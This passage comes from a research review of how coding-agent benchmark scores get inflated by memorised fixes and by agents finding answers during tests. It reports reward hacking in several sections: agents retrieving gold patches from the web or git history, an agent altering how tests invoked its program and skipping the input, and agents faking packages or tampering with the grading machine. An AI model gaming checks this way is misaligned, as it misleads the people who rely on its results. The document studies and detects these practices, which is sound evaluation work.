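Easy tasks are a larger problem. Grosse's report practically contains the fix, so a model that had never seen the task might also write the same patch five times. Song's three control tasks were much harder, with solve rates below 50% on public leaderboards. A fair control would use equally easy tasks that the model can't have seen. Song also reports that the django-11099 patches applied cleanly even though the model wasn't shown the repository. This is better evidence of memory, because the model must have known the text of the file, though perhaps not the fix.

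### Comparing passing patches with the original

The creators of SWE Atlas checked for memorisation without asking the models anything. Raghavendra and colleagues took the patches that had passed and measured how many of their added lines also appeared in the gold patch. If $A$ is the set of lines that the agent added and $B$ is the set that the gold patch added, the similarity is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

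On the refactoring tasks, which come from real merged pull requests, the average was 0.51 for Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On the test-writing tasks, the average was between 0.08 and 0.11 for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

The refactoring figures mean that the agents shared roughly half to two thirds of their added lines with the gold patch, assuming patches of similar length. Raghavendra and colleagues interpret the figures as a third to a half, which is too low. If two patches each add 100 lines and share 68, the similarity is 68 shared lines divided by 132 distinct lines, or about 0.51. A similarity of 0.35 corresponds to about 52 shared lines.

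That still doesn't show memorisation. Refactoring moves existing code around, and 64% of these tasks specify the new code's interface, so independent solutions will share many lines. Interpreting 0.51 requires knowing how similar two independently written solutions are.

Copying should show up as a cluster of patches with similarity near 1. Raghavendra and colleagues say the distribution doesn't fit verbatim memorisation, but they publish only averages. An average of 0.51 could come from patches that all overlap by about half, or from a mixture of near-copies and unrelated patches. They acknowledge that their check doesn't rule out contamination.

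Like Anthropic's screen, this check misses a model that remembers the logic of a fix but writes it differently. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of recall especially likely after a long agent run.

### Whether the memory raised the score

OpenAI's main evidence that memory affects scores is the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. They make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so memory could have added at most 6.2 points through them. The `edit_only` case, where GPT-5.2 seemed to draw on Django's release notes, shows how memory could plausibly turn a fail into a pass. But OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 31 a strong model could have solved by good guessing. Finding out would require testing an equally capable model that had never seen the fixes.

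Wu and colleagues instead compared tasks whose fixes a model had probably seen with tasks whose fixes it probably hadn't. They first tested whether the repository was in the training data, using snippets that recur there and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. The model gets the code up to that word and has to supply it. If it succeeds on $k$ of $n$ snippets, and would succeed on a share $P_0$ by chance, the p-value is

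$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} P_0^{\,i}\,(1 - P_0)^{n-i}$$

With $P_0$ at 0.1, getting 10 of 30 right gives a p-value of about 0.0005. The full method also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words. If the repository passes, the researchers check its public history to see whether the fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff. On three open models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks with an AUC above 0.9, while four probability-based tests performed close to chance.

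The best Claude 4 entry on the leaderboard solved 76.8% of all tasks and 70.1% of the 174 that counted as clean. For GPT-4, the figures were 22.4% and 12.9%. The drop was 42.5% of the original score for GPT-4 but 8.7% for Claude 4, and Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalise better.

The clean tasks may simply be harder, though. Most of the fixes predate the models' training cutoffs, so a task usually counts as clean because the project later removed or rewrote the fix. Code that needed rewriting may already have been difficult to repair. The comparison needs a model trained on neither group of fixes, to show how much of the difference is due to difficulty.

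Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by disguising the same tasks. They reworded the issue and renamed the project's files, classes and functions, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. A translation layer kept the program working. The models ran in mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Original | Reworded issue only | New names only | All changes |
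|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

Rewording the issue made little difference, so the models weren't relying on its exact wording. The new names caused most of the drop in scores. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points, but it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall.

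Renaming might hurt even a model with no memory of the project, because `LedgerSuite` is a misleading name for a class that handles database queries. As a control, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise alone does little harm, but the result is not conclusive. On Verified, the model solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. A similar drop here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

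The number of actions an agent takes is more informative. For GPT-5.4-mini, the disguise raised it by 76% on Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same patch. Familiarity with the code therefore seems to make the public tasks easier to navigate.

However, the disguise prevents a model from using its general knowledge of Django as well as any fix it has memorised. That general knowledge helps someone who uses the model to maintain Django, but not a company with private code. The 6 to 11 points lost by the models in the table are a reasonable first estimate of how much familiarity raised their scores, but memorised fixes may account for only part of that gain.

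The tests support different claims and need different controls:

| Test | What a positive result supports | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 15-turn questioning | Contamination and memorisation | The same questions about tasks newer than the model |
| File naming by Liang and colleagues | Familiarity with the project, and possibly contamination | Issues of the same age that the benchmark left out |
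| Gradual hints by Chen and colleagues | Memorisation | The same hints on newer tasks |
| Song's repeated sessions | Memorisation | Equally easy tasks that the model can't have seen |
| Patch similarity by Raghavendra and colleagues | Memorisation, if there are many near-copies | Similarity between independent solutions |
| Repository test by Wu and colleagues | Contamination | Repositories created after training ended |
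| Disguised repositories by Chen and colleagues | A higher score from familiar code | The same disguise on many newer tasks |

### When a model recalls nothing

A model that fails to recall a fix may still have trained on it, partly because recall depends on chance. If a model would reproduce a fix on 1% of attempts, 15 independent attempts would all miss it about 86% of the time.

The result also depends on the question. A model that learned Django's fix from a later release may not associate it with the number 11099, so asking by ID would not elicit it. The same model might remember the fix once it opened the right file during the test. Questions about the patch could also miss what GPT-5.2 knew about `edit_only`, since that seems to have come from release notes. And a company may train its models not to recite long passages, which would hide the memory without removing it.

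Contamination doesn't always help a model solve a task. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks that the ten leading systems on SWE-bench Verified all failed, even though the fixes were probably in their training data. In 16 of these, the main problem was that the systems looked in the wrong part of the code. One Django task needed a one-line change to a function that returns a time zone's name, but a model rewrote a different function in the database code.

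A failure to recall the fix would be more informative if the tester also asked about text that the model almost certainly trained on, such as other functions from the same version of Django. If the model could recite those functions but not the fix, it would be less likely to have memorised the fix. If it could recite neither, the questions may be bad at bringing out what it remembers.

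## Comparing scores on public tasks with scores on new or altered ones

Asking a model to recite a fix can show what it remembers, but not how much that memory raises its score. A more direct test is to compare the model's scores on public tasks with its scores on tasks it can't have seen. Testers can use tasks written after the model's training ended, tasks kept private, or public tasks altered so that remembered details no longer fit.

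A drop in score from public tasks to new ones is good evidence of overfitting only if the two sets of tasks are otherwise closely matched. Claude Fable 5, for example, falls from 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified to 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, but this is weak evidence of overfitting because Pro's tasks are harder and the ones used for this score are also public. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, nevertheless takes the drop between the two benchmarks as showing "the scale of benchmark inflation". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a matched control, a set of never-released tasks that are as difficult as the public ones and run under the same protocol.

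### Early comparisons

In an early example from mathematics, researchers in 2024 wrote GSM1k, a private counterpart to the public word problems in GSM8K, and some models were less accurate on the new problems. Another team did the same that year for a public question-answering test. They compared scores only after the new questions had passed four statistical checks for similarity to the old ones, and the largest gap was 16 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against using that figure to correct coding scores, which seems right because answering a question has little in common with repairing a repository.

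Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) compared existing problems within HumanEval and within MBPP, a set of 974 short programming tasks from Google, according to how closely each resembled the training data. Ganhotra reports that they found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between performance on the most and least similar problems. Difficulty probably explains some of these gaps, because a problem that resembles a lot of training text is likely to be common, and common problems tend to be easy.

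### Correcting for difficulty

An older model can help separate difficulty from overfitting. Suppose a model released before the benchmark existed scores 50% on the public tasks and 40% on new ones. Nobody could have tuned it to the benchmark, so its 10-point gap suggests that the new tasks are harder. A newer model scores 80% and 62%, a gap of 18 points. Subtracting the older model's gap leaves 8 points as a candidate for overfitting:

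$$(80 - 62) - (50 - 40) = 8$$

The newer model gained 30 points on the public tasks and 22 on the new ones, so 8 of the 30 points may be inflation. The same calculation is used to compare long and short prompts on public and held-out tasks, with two models here in place of the two prompts.

This assumes that the extra difficulty costs both models the same number of points. Other assumptions are just as reasonable, and they give very different answers:

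| Effect of the extra difficulty | Newer model's expected score on new tasks | Candidate for overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Both models lose 10 points | 70% | 8 points |
| Both models keep four fifths of their score | 64% | 2 points |
| Both models' odds of success fall by a third | 73% | 11 points |

In the last row, the older model's odds fall from 1:1 to 2:3, so the newer model's should fall from 4:1 to 8:3, or 73%. This calculation is consistent with the S-shaped curve used in Epoch AI's capabilities index if scores on both sets of tasks rise equally steeply with capability. I would be wary of any estimate that holds under one row but not another.

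The older model can also be a poor baseline. It may know less about recent versions of the software, which would widen its gap on new tasks and hide overfitting in the newer model. Many of SWE-bench's fixes were also on GitHub for years before the benchmark appeared, so even a model that predates the benchmark could have memorised some of them. Subtracting one model's gap from the other's removes any inflation that the two share.

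Chance also affects the 8 points. With 500 tasks in each set, the margin of error is about 6 points if the newer model fails only 2% of the tasks in each set that the older one solved. With only 57 new tasks, the margin is about 13 points.

### Tasks dated after training

LiveCodeBench records the publication date of each of its short algorithmic problems, so testers can limit a model's score to problems published after its training. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to whole repositories. They started with about 450,000 pull requests and had a language model write installation instructions for each project. After they checked each fix against its tests, as in SWE-bench, 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories remained. For the leaderboard, they run every model five times in the same minimal scaffold and mark any result that includes tasks older than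 the model.

Their 2025 results allow the same calculation with real scores. The December 2024 release of DeepSeek-V3 solved 35.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 21.9% of new tasks from March and April 2025. The March 2025 release solved 39.7% and 21.3%. The gap between public and new tasks grew by 5.1 points, so none of the public gain carried over. On tasks from January 2025, however, the two releases solved 19.1% and 21.7%, and the gap grew by only 1.9 points. Both releases also came out after SWE-bench Verified, so neither is a clean baseline.

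Meta's models showed the opposite pattern. Llama 4 Maverick scored 2.1 points lower than Llama 3.3 70B on Verified but 1.0 point higher on the March and April tasks.

Badertdinov and colleagues conclude only that contamination might have inflated some models' scores. Their new tasks may also contain more flaws than those in Verified, which engineers had reviewed by hand. The researchers trained a model to judge whether each task's tests were fair, and it agreed with human labels 67% of the time.

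Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, found a larger drop on 1,319 tasks built from issues dated January 2024 onwards in 93 repositories. The best score on the new tasks was 19.25%, against 43.2% on SWE-bench in a controlled comparison. They suggest models may be overfitting to the old benchmark. The new repositories are smaller, averaging 85,000 lines of Python, so code size doesn't explain the drop. But without a model that predates SWE-bench, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from vaguer issues or stricter tests. Some of the 2024 issues may also have been in the training data of the models tested, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025.

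The public SWE-rebench leaderboard (2026) includes more recent models, and its February edition has 57 tasks from 46 repositories. The table compares those results with scores on SWE-benchVerified. The Claude scores on Verified come from Anthropic, and the others come from *SWE-Touch* (2026), which tested all its models in the same set-up.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks, February 2026 | Gap |
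|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 60.0% | 17.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 65.3% | 15.5 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 72.7% | 62.7% | 10.0 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 44.7% | 12.5 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 54.6% | 21.1 points |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 51.9% | 24.6 points |

Opus 4.6 has a slightly smaller gap than Sonnet 4.5, so there is no sign that Anthropic's gain between the two models was limited to the public tasks. This evidence is weak, though, because Opus's 5.3-point lead on the new tasks is a difference of only three tasks.

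MiniMax M2.7 looks more suspicious. It beat GLM-5.1 by 3.8 points on Verified but trailed it by 10.8 on the new tasks, which is what overfitting would produce. Luck or the different scaffolds could also explain the reversal, since 10.8 points is only about six tasks. M2.7 may simply cope badly with disruption. *SWE-Touch* mainly tests how agents manage when a user also edits the code, and there M2.7 lost 13.8 points while GLM-5.1 lost 4.3.

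The size of these gaps depends heavily on the test conditions. The same model, Kimi K2.5, scored 37.9% in SWE-rebench's January edition and 58.5% in February. Between the two editions, the tasks changed, and the team removed an 80-step limit and began telling models the names of functions that some tests call. The gap between the model's Verified and SWE-rebench scores would have been about 20 points larger in January than in February.

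New tasks also age quickly. The version of GPT-5.4 on the February leaderboard is dated 5 March, so even those tasks are slightly older than the model, though they are probably newer than its training data. Labs can also train a model on the same kind of task, which teaches it the format without revealing the answers to next month's tasks. *SWE-MeM* (2026) trained coding agents on tasks from SWE-rebench's public collection.

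### Tasks kept private

Private tasks can stay unseen for longer. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* splits its 1,865 tasks into three sets. The 731 public tasks come from open-source projects. Another 276 come from the private code of 18 startups, and Scale publishes models' scores on these but not the tasks themselves. The remaining 858 come from other open-source projects, and Scale publishes neither the tasks nor the scores.

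The private scores from 2026 in this table come from Morph (2026), a vendor that tracks Scale's leaderboards, and from an older copy of its page at Wombatech.

| Model | Public tasks | Startup tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 points |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 points |
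| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 points |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points |

Every model scores lower on the private startup tasks, which Scale describes as harder. Whether the gap grows as public scores rise matters more than the gap itself, and for Claude it didn't grow. Opus 4.6 scored 29.2 points higher than Opus 4.1 on the public tasks and 29.3 points higher on the private ones. If it had gained mainly by memorising public fixes, its private score should have risen less.

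OpenAI's gap grew by 7.5 points, which is within the margin of error of about 9 points, assuming the four scores are independent. The result also depends on the assumption about difficulty. If the startup tasks reduce both models' odds of success by the same factor, GPT-5.4 should score about 46% on them, only 2 points above its actual score.

Changes in Scale's procedure complicate these comparisons. GPT-5 now scores 41.8% on the public tasks, up from about 23%, probably because Scale now allows 250 turns with no cost limit. Some earlier runs had a cost cap and only 50 turns. Much of the apparent progress between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 may come from the looser limits. These limits should raise scores on both sets, so they distort comparisons of the gap between the sets less.

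This evidence also doesn't cover the strongest models. Morph reports that Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had no entry on either of Scale's leaderboards in October. Opus 5.5's published public score of 89.9% is not directly comparable with the best private score of 51.5%, because the private score comes from a different model in a different scaffold.

The 858 held-back tasks would make a better comparison, because they come from the same kind of open-source project as the public ones. The models may have trained on the code, but nobody outside Scale could have tuned a model or scaffold to those tasks. Scale could publish the scores without revealing the tasks.

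Outsiders can't check whether private tasks are sound. The startup tasks may have flaws like those OpenAI found in Pro's public tasks. Companies' own tests are even harder to judge, because the company reporting the score may also have trained the model with the test in mind. Ganhotra gives the example of Cursor, a maker of programming tools, which led its Composer 2.5 announcement with scores on its own CursorBench.

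In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) compromised by releasing 24 of the 100 tasks they wrote and holding back the other 76. On 80 of the 100 tasks, none of the seven leading models they tested got full credit in all five runs. They selected the tasks to be difficult for current models, so this result isn't evidence that scores on other benchmarks are inflated. But if they repeated the test in a year and a gap had opened between scores on the released and held-back tasks, that would be good evidence of overfitting.

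Some comparisons find no drop on new tasks. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which covers electrical engineering, OpenAI's Codex averaged 0.973 out of 1 on public cases and 0.995 on newly generated ones. The other two agents also did at least as well on the new cases. With scores so close to the maximum, though, the test had little room to show overfitting.

### Public tasks in disguise

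Altering a public task keeps the underlying bug the same, so a lower score is less likely to come from a harder bug. When Chen and colleagues disguised whole repositories, the three models they ran on all of SWE-bench Verified lost 6 to 11 points. In the two models whose actions they analysed, more than 80% of the extra actions went into finding and examining code rather than editing or testing it. Familiarity seems to help mainly with locating the bug. DeepSeek-V4-Flash more than doubled its actions and lost 6 points, while GPT-5.4-mini searched less and lost 11.

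They also disguised three repositories used for answering questions about code. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.35 to 65.71 and DeepSeek's from 72.97 to 72.42. These tasks don't ask for a fix, so memorised patches can't explain the drops. Memorised patches probably don't explain all of the loss on SWE-bench Verified either.

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, made smaller changes that did not affect the program's behaviour. They swapped the branches of conditions, renamed local variables, split strings and inserted code that never runs. They tested four models in two scaffolds on 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Pro. Each agent attempted each task 20 times in its original form and once in each of 20 altered versions.

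The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, but only six of the drops were statistically significant. The largest was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent on Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two thirds of it.

Mahmud and colleagues read 20 of the runs and found several reasons other than memory that altered code is harder. Opus searched for a keyword from one issue and was distracted by unused strings containing the same word, which the researchers had planted. Kimi K2.5 attributed a failing test to a split string and submitted an incorrect patch. Agents can also undo the alterations, as MiniMax M2.5 did after finding them in the project's history.

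The average drop was smaller on Verified (1.3 points in mini-SWE-agent and 1.7 in OpenCode) than on Pro (1.9 and 3.7). If the drops came mainly from losing access to memorised answers, they should have been larger on Verified, where OpenAI found stronger contamination. They seem to come more from difficulty with awkward code. But the edits didn't change file or class names, which a model could still have used to recall a fix.

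### Luu's hidden speed tests

Luu's experiment with pattern-matching software shows that hidden tests can expose overfitting that instructions fail to prevent. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol spent about a month making its program faster. It could see rebar, a large public suite of speed tests, but Luu had told it not to overfit. Luu then checked the program on a separate set of tests from the search tool ripgrep.

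Luu compared the speed of the agent's program with that of the Rust language's pattern-matching engine. A difficult pattern should slow both programs, so the Rust engine serves as a baseline, much as an older model does for coding scores. The agent's program appeared to be 1.4 times faster than the Rust engine on the visible tests but was 10 times slower on the hidden ones, even excluding cases that timed out.

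The program got down to 2.4 times slower than Rust's only after Luu told the agent about the hidden set, and it was still 4 times slower on the hidden tests Luu considered important. Mentioning the hidden set seems to have worked better than asking the agent not to overfit, though Luu hasn't tried this often enough to know whether it works in general.

The visible result was also wrong. The agent had changed how the tests called its program, which allowed shortcuts that the original suite did not. With this corrected, the program was 1.5 times slower than Rust's on the visible tests. The hidden result was then 1.6 times worse than the visible one, down from 3.4 times, so much of the apparent overfitting came from the incorrect visible score.

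Luu wrote the post quickly and warns that its numbers are more likely than usual to be wrong. The hidden tests may also favour the Rust engine, because ripgrep uses it. After further work, the agent claimed its program was 1.28 times faster on the visible tests, but Luu found more cheating within about a minute. In one test, the program was supposed to count matches in a text but returned the answer without reading it.

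## Answers found during the test

A model with clean training data can still get an inflated score through run-time retrieval, which means finding a bug's published fix during the test. An agent with web access may find the merged pull request or a later release of the software. Even without web access, it may find the fix in the repository itself, because some benchmarks include each project's change history past the date of the bug report.

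The usual remedy of testing a model on tasks newer than its training data is weaker when the model can find answers during the test. Reiter points out that a model that searches the web can find test data published after its training cut-off. A recent bug is therefore a held-out task only if the agent can't look up the fix.

### Cursor's retrieval study

Cursor measured how often agents do this. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that the company had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, one for each public task, with the model at its maximum effort setting. The auditor saw the task and all of the agent's actions, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. The fix came from the web in 57% of runs and from the repository's history in 9%.

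In one run on a related benchmark, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq. The copy of jq on the test machine was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. Another agent found a web page that showed the benchmark's hidden tests and gold patch.

Cursor then removed the repositories' history, allowed web access only to sites for installing software packages, and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score changed by less than a point.

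Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Composer, and the study recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own CursorBench. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 scores 63.2% on CursorBench and Opus 4.8 scores 63.8%, while Composer trails Opus by 19 points on the sealed version of SWE-bench Pro. But the study also reflects badly on Composer, whose score fell the most on SWE-bench Pro, and a company trying only to embarrass its rivals would probably have left that out.

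Cursor's copies of the test environments also predated a change by SWE-bench's maintainers that removes later history. Newer copies should leak less through that history, but the change doesn't affect access to the web, where Opus 4.8 found most of the fixes.

### Why the score fell by only 14 points

Opus 4.8 must have been able to solve many of the tasks whose answers it looked up. It looked up the answer in 63% of its successful runs. If it had failed all of those tasks without lookups, its score would have fallen to about 32%, but Cursor measured 73.0%.

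A rough calculation shows how many. Retrieved successes made up 63% of 87.1%, or about 55% of all tasks. Suppose that sealing the environment affected only those tasks. The share $u$ that the model could still solve is then

$$u = 1 - \frac{87.1 - 73.0}{0.63 \times 87.1} \approx 0.74$$

So Opus 4.8 could solve roughly three quarters of the tasks whose answers it had looked up without looking them up. Dan and colleagues found something similar while repairing SWE-bench Pro. A leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of those (68%) when they blocked the site.

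The 63% therefore measures behaviour, and the 14 points are a better estimate of inflation. Neither is exact. Jain doesn't report how often the auditor was wrong, and sealing the environment also removed documentation and older history that a programmer might properly use. Losing them probably didn't matter much, since Opus 4.6 scored about the same without them, although a newer model might use them better. The model may also have solved some sealed tasks with fixes memorised from its training data.

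### The gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8

Retrieval has a larger effect on the measured improvement between models, because it raised the newer model's score and barely changed the older one's. Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual show this at two effort settings:

| Setting | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum effort, open | 76.3% | 91.2% | 14.8 points |
| Maximum effort, sealed | 76.1% | 82.0% | 6.0 points |
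| High effort, open | 76.1% | 83.1% | 7.0 points |
| High effort, sealed | 75.2% | 79.3% | 4.0 points |

When Cursor sealed the environment, about 60% of the gain disappeared at maximum effort and about 40% at high effort. Going from high to maximum effort raised Opus 4.8's score by 8.1 points in the open environment and 2.8 in the sealed one, so the extra effort seems to have helped largely by giving the model more chances to find the fix.

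Some of the best evidence for the critics is that the gap between the open and sealed scores grew with newer Claude models. At maximum effort, it was 0.3 points for Opus 4.6, 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. The gaps for GPT models were at most 3.8 points. The 6.0 points that remained for Opus 4.8 are probably a real improvement, because they exceed the margin of error, which is about 3.6 points if 10% of outcomes on the 300 tasks change by chance between two runs.

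Subtracting Cursor's 14 points from Anthropic's published score would be a mistake, though. Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, which is already below Cursor's sealed result of 73.0% and nearly 18 points below its open one. Anthropic's evaluation probably gave the model much less opportunity to look up answers. Opus 4.8's published gain of 15.8 points over Opus 4.6 may therefore be mostly free of inflation from looked-up answers, even though the gain in Cursor's open environment was not.

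### Disagreement about Opus 4.6

Cursor's near-zero result for Opus 4.6 also depends on the set-up. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 commercial models on SWE-bench Pro with the internet off, both with and without the later history. Both runs kept the earlier history, which a programmer could have seen at the time. Without the later history, Opus 4.6 fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each lost more than 3 points, and most of the other models' scores barely changed.

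In 4.7% of tasks, Opus 4.6 opened the exact change that fixed the bug and then passed. This figure is a minimum, because an agent can also learn the answer from a neighbouring change or a later release.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) removed later history from SWE-bench Multilingual. An earlier clean-up had covered only the Python repositories. None of the eight models tested scored higher afterwards, which would be unlikely if the change made no difference. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, compared with about 4 to 5 at the two highest effort settings in Cursor's tests, even though Cursor had also restricted web access.

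The size of the effect therefore depends on the model, scaffold and prompt. If Opus 4.6 had also been looking up answers in some evaluations, correcting both scores could leave the gain to Opus 4.8 about the same or increase it. Gupta and colleagues measured 68.5% for Opus 4.8 without removing the later history, 11.0 points above Opus 4.6 under the same conditions. If Opus 4.8 scored the same with that history removed, the gain would be 17.9 points, but they don't report that run.

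Leaks can also make one scaffold look better than another. Gupta and colleagues' scaffold seemed to beat Anthropic's published score for Opus 4.6 by 4 points, but after they removed the later history, it was almost 3 points behind.

### What the prompt can change

Cutting Claude Code's system prompt doesn't stop an agent from looking up the fixes during a test, because they remain in the repository's history and on the web. Outsiders can't tell whether the agents in Anthropic's evaluations had access to them.

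A prompt can still affect how often an agent looks in the repository's history. Gupta and colleagues added a few lines to the system prompt that told four Qwen models to study this history before editing. The lines are reasonable advice for a programmer and don't mention a benchmark, but they raised Qwen3.6 27B's score on the leaky version of SWE-bench Pro from 51.4% to 66.8%. With the usual prompt and the later history removed, the model scored 49.7%.

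Other instructions can accidentally have the same effect. Jain reports that attempts to retrieve answers increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin, of the AI company Poolside, say that telling one of their models not to cheat measurably reduced the behaviour but did not end it. Removing a long prompt could therefore increase or reduce retrieval, depending on what the prompt contained, and an increase could hide a real loss of ability.

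Some of the tendency probably comes from training. Poolside noticed the problem when a model in training improved by about 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, to around 64%, without a similar jump on other benchmarks. The model had been finding fixes in the repository history, and reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the tests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, blocked the leaks and found that nearly every model tested still tried to recover the answer, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers. If so, the tendency is in the models' weights, and deleting instructions won't remove it.

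### SWE-Bench Pro V2

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues released a repaired benchmark that addresses both retrieval and broken tasks. They repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89. Those 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, about twice the share OpenAI had estimated was broken, but many of the repairs were minor. In 223 tasks, they changed only the files used for grading. Another 119 repairs mostly added a detail that the tests required but the instructions had left out.

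Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the tasks that earlier checks had flagged. When one of them rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the task from the new text. The team discarded 33 tasks because their tests were too weak.

During a run, the agent can now connect only to the model. The grader then applies the agent's patch in a clean container, which is a fresh copy of the environment. The old grader ran on the machine the agent had just used, so an agent could pass by tampering with the machine instead of fixing the bug. Some agents that couldn't download a software package made a fake one. Their solutions passed on their own machines but failed in the clean container.

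Despite the stricter rules, the leading systems solve almost everything:

| System | All 642 tasks | 51 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

These scores support the defenders' case, since the best models evidently don't need to look up answers to do well. They also suggest that broken tasks had been holding scores down. Opus 5's published score on the original benchmark was 79.2%, so it failed about 152 tasks. On V2 it failed four. Even if it had failed every discarded task, it must now pass at least 59 tasks that it failed before. The two runs used different settings, but that is unlikely to account for most of the improvement.

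The repairs may slightly favour Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Dan and colleagues looked for faulty tasks by examining those two models' failed attempts, so they were more likely to notice a test that unfairly rejected a solution from either of them than one that unfairly rejected a solution from Gemini.

The 99.4% figure would also be expected if the model remembered the fixes, and the new rules don't prevent that, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge. The large differences on the hardest tasks don't rule out memorisation either, because larger models tend to be both more capable and better at memorising. Disguising the repositories, as Chen and colleagues did with SWE-bench Verified, would be a useful next test.

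V2 also gives a more reassuring figure for retrieval. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Opus 5 contacted sites that host code in only 32 of 642 runs (5%). This fits a report described in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But Opus 5 had little reason to look for answers on V2. If agents search mainly when they are stuck, as Gui's results suggest, the rate could be much higher on a harder benchmark.

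### Hidden tests and transcripts

Evaluators who can't seal the environment need to detect cheating afterwards. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared two ways to do this. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 difficult problems from LiveCodeBench and left most of the tests where the agents could read or edit them. They withheld up to ten tests per problem without telling the agents, so a program that only stored the visible answers should fail the hidden tests.

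Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks, and three relied on a shortcut that didn't solve the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Some bad solutions also passed the hidden tests, including three by Claude Code whose shortcuts happened to work on every test.

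A language model that read the problem and the finished program did better. On problems with clear instructions, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. On nine problems where the tests contradicted or went beyond the instructions, it raised two false alarms and missed two cases. These counts come from only 12 correctly identified cases, and people didn't check every solution that the detectors passed. Gabor and colleagues also cite research in which AI judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench than on LiveCodeBench.

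To detect a retrieved fix, an auditor needs the transcript, the record of what the agent did, where a search for the original fix is usually visible. Hidden tests are almost useless for this because an accurate copy of the gold patch is a correct fix and passes them. Reading only the finished code doesn't help much either, because the auditor can't tell whether a familiar patch came from the web, from memory or from independent work.

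The US standards agency NIST uses AI reviewers to read transcripts, and gives them a list of known kinds of cheating for each benchmark, with examples of what counts. NIST reports that its reviewers became more reliable when they also had the intended solution. Cursor's auditor had the task and the transcript, but Jain doesn't mention giving it the original fix.

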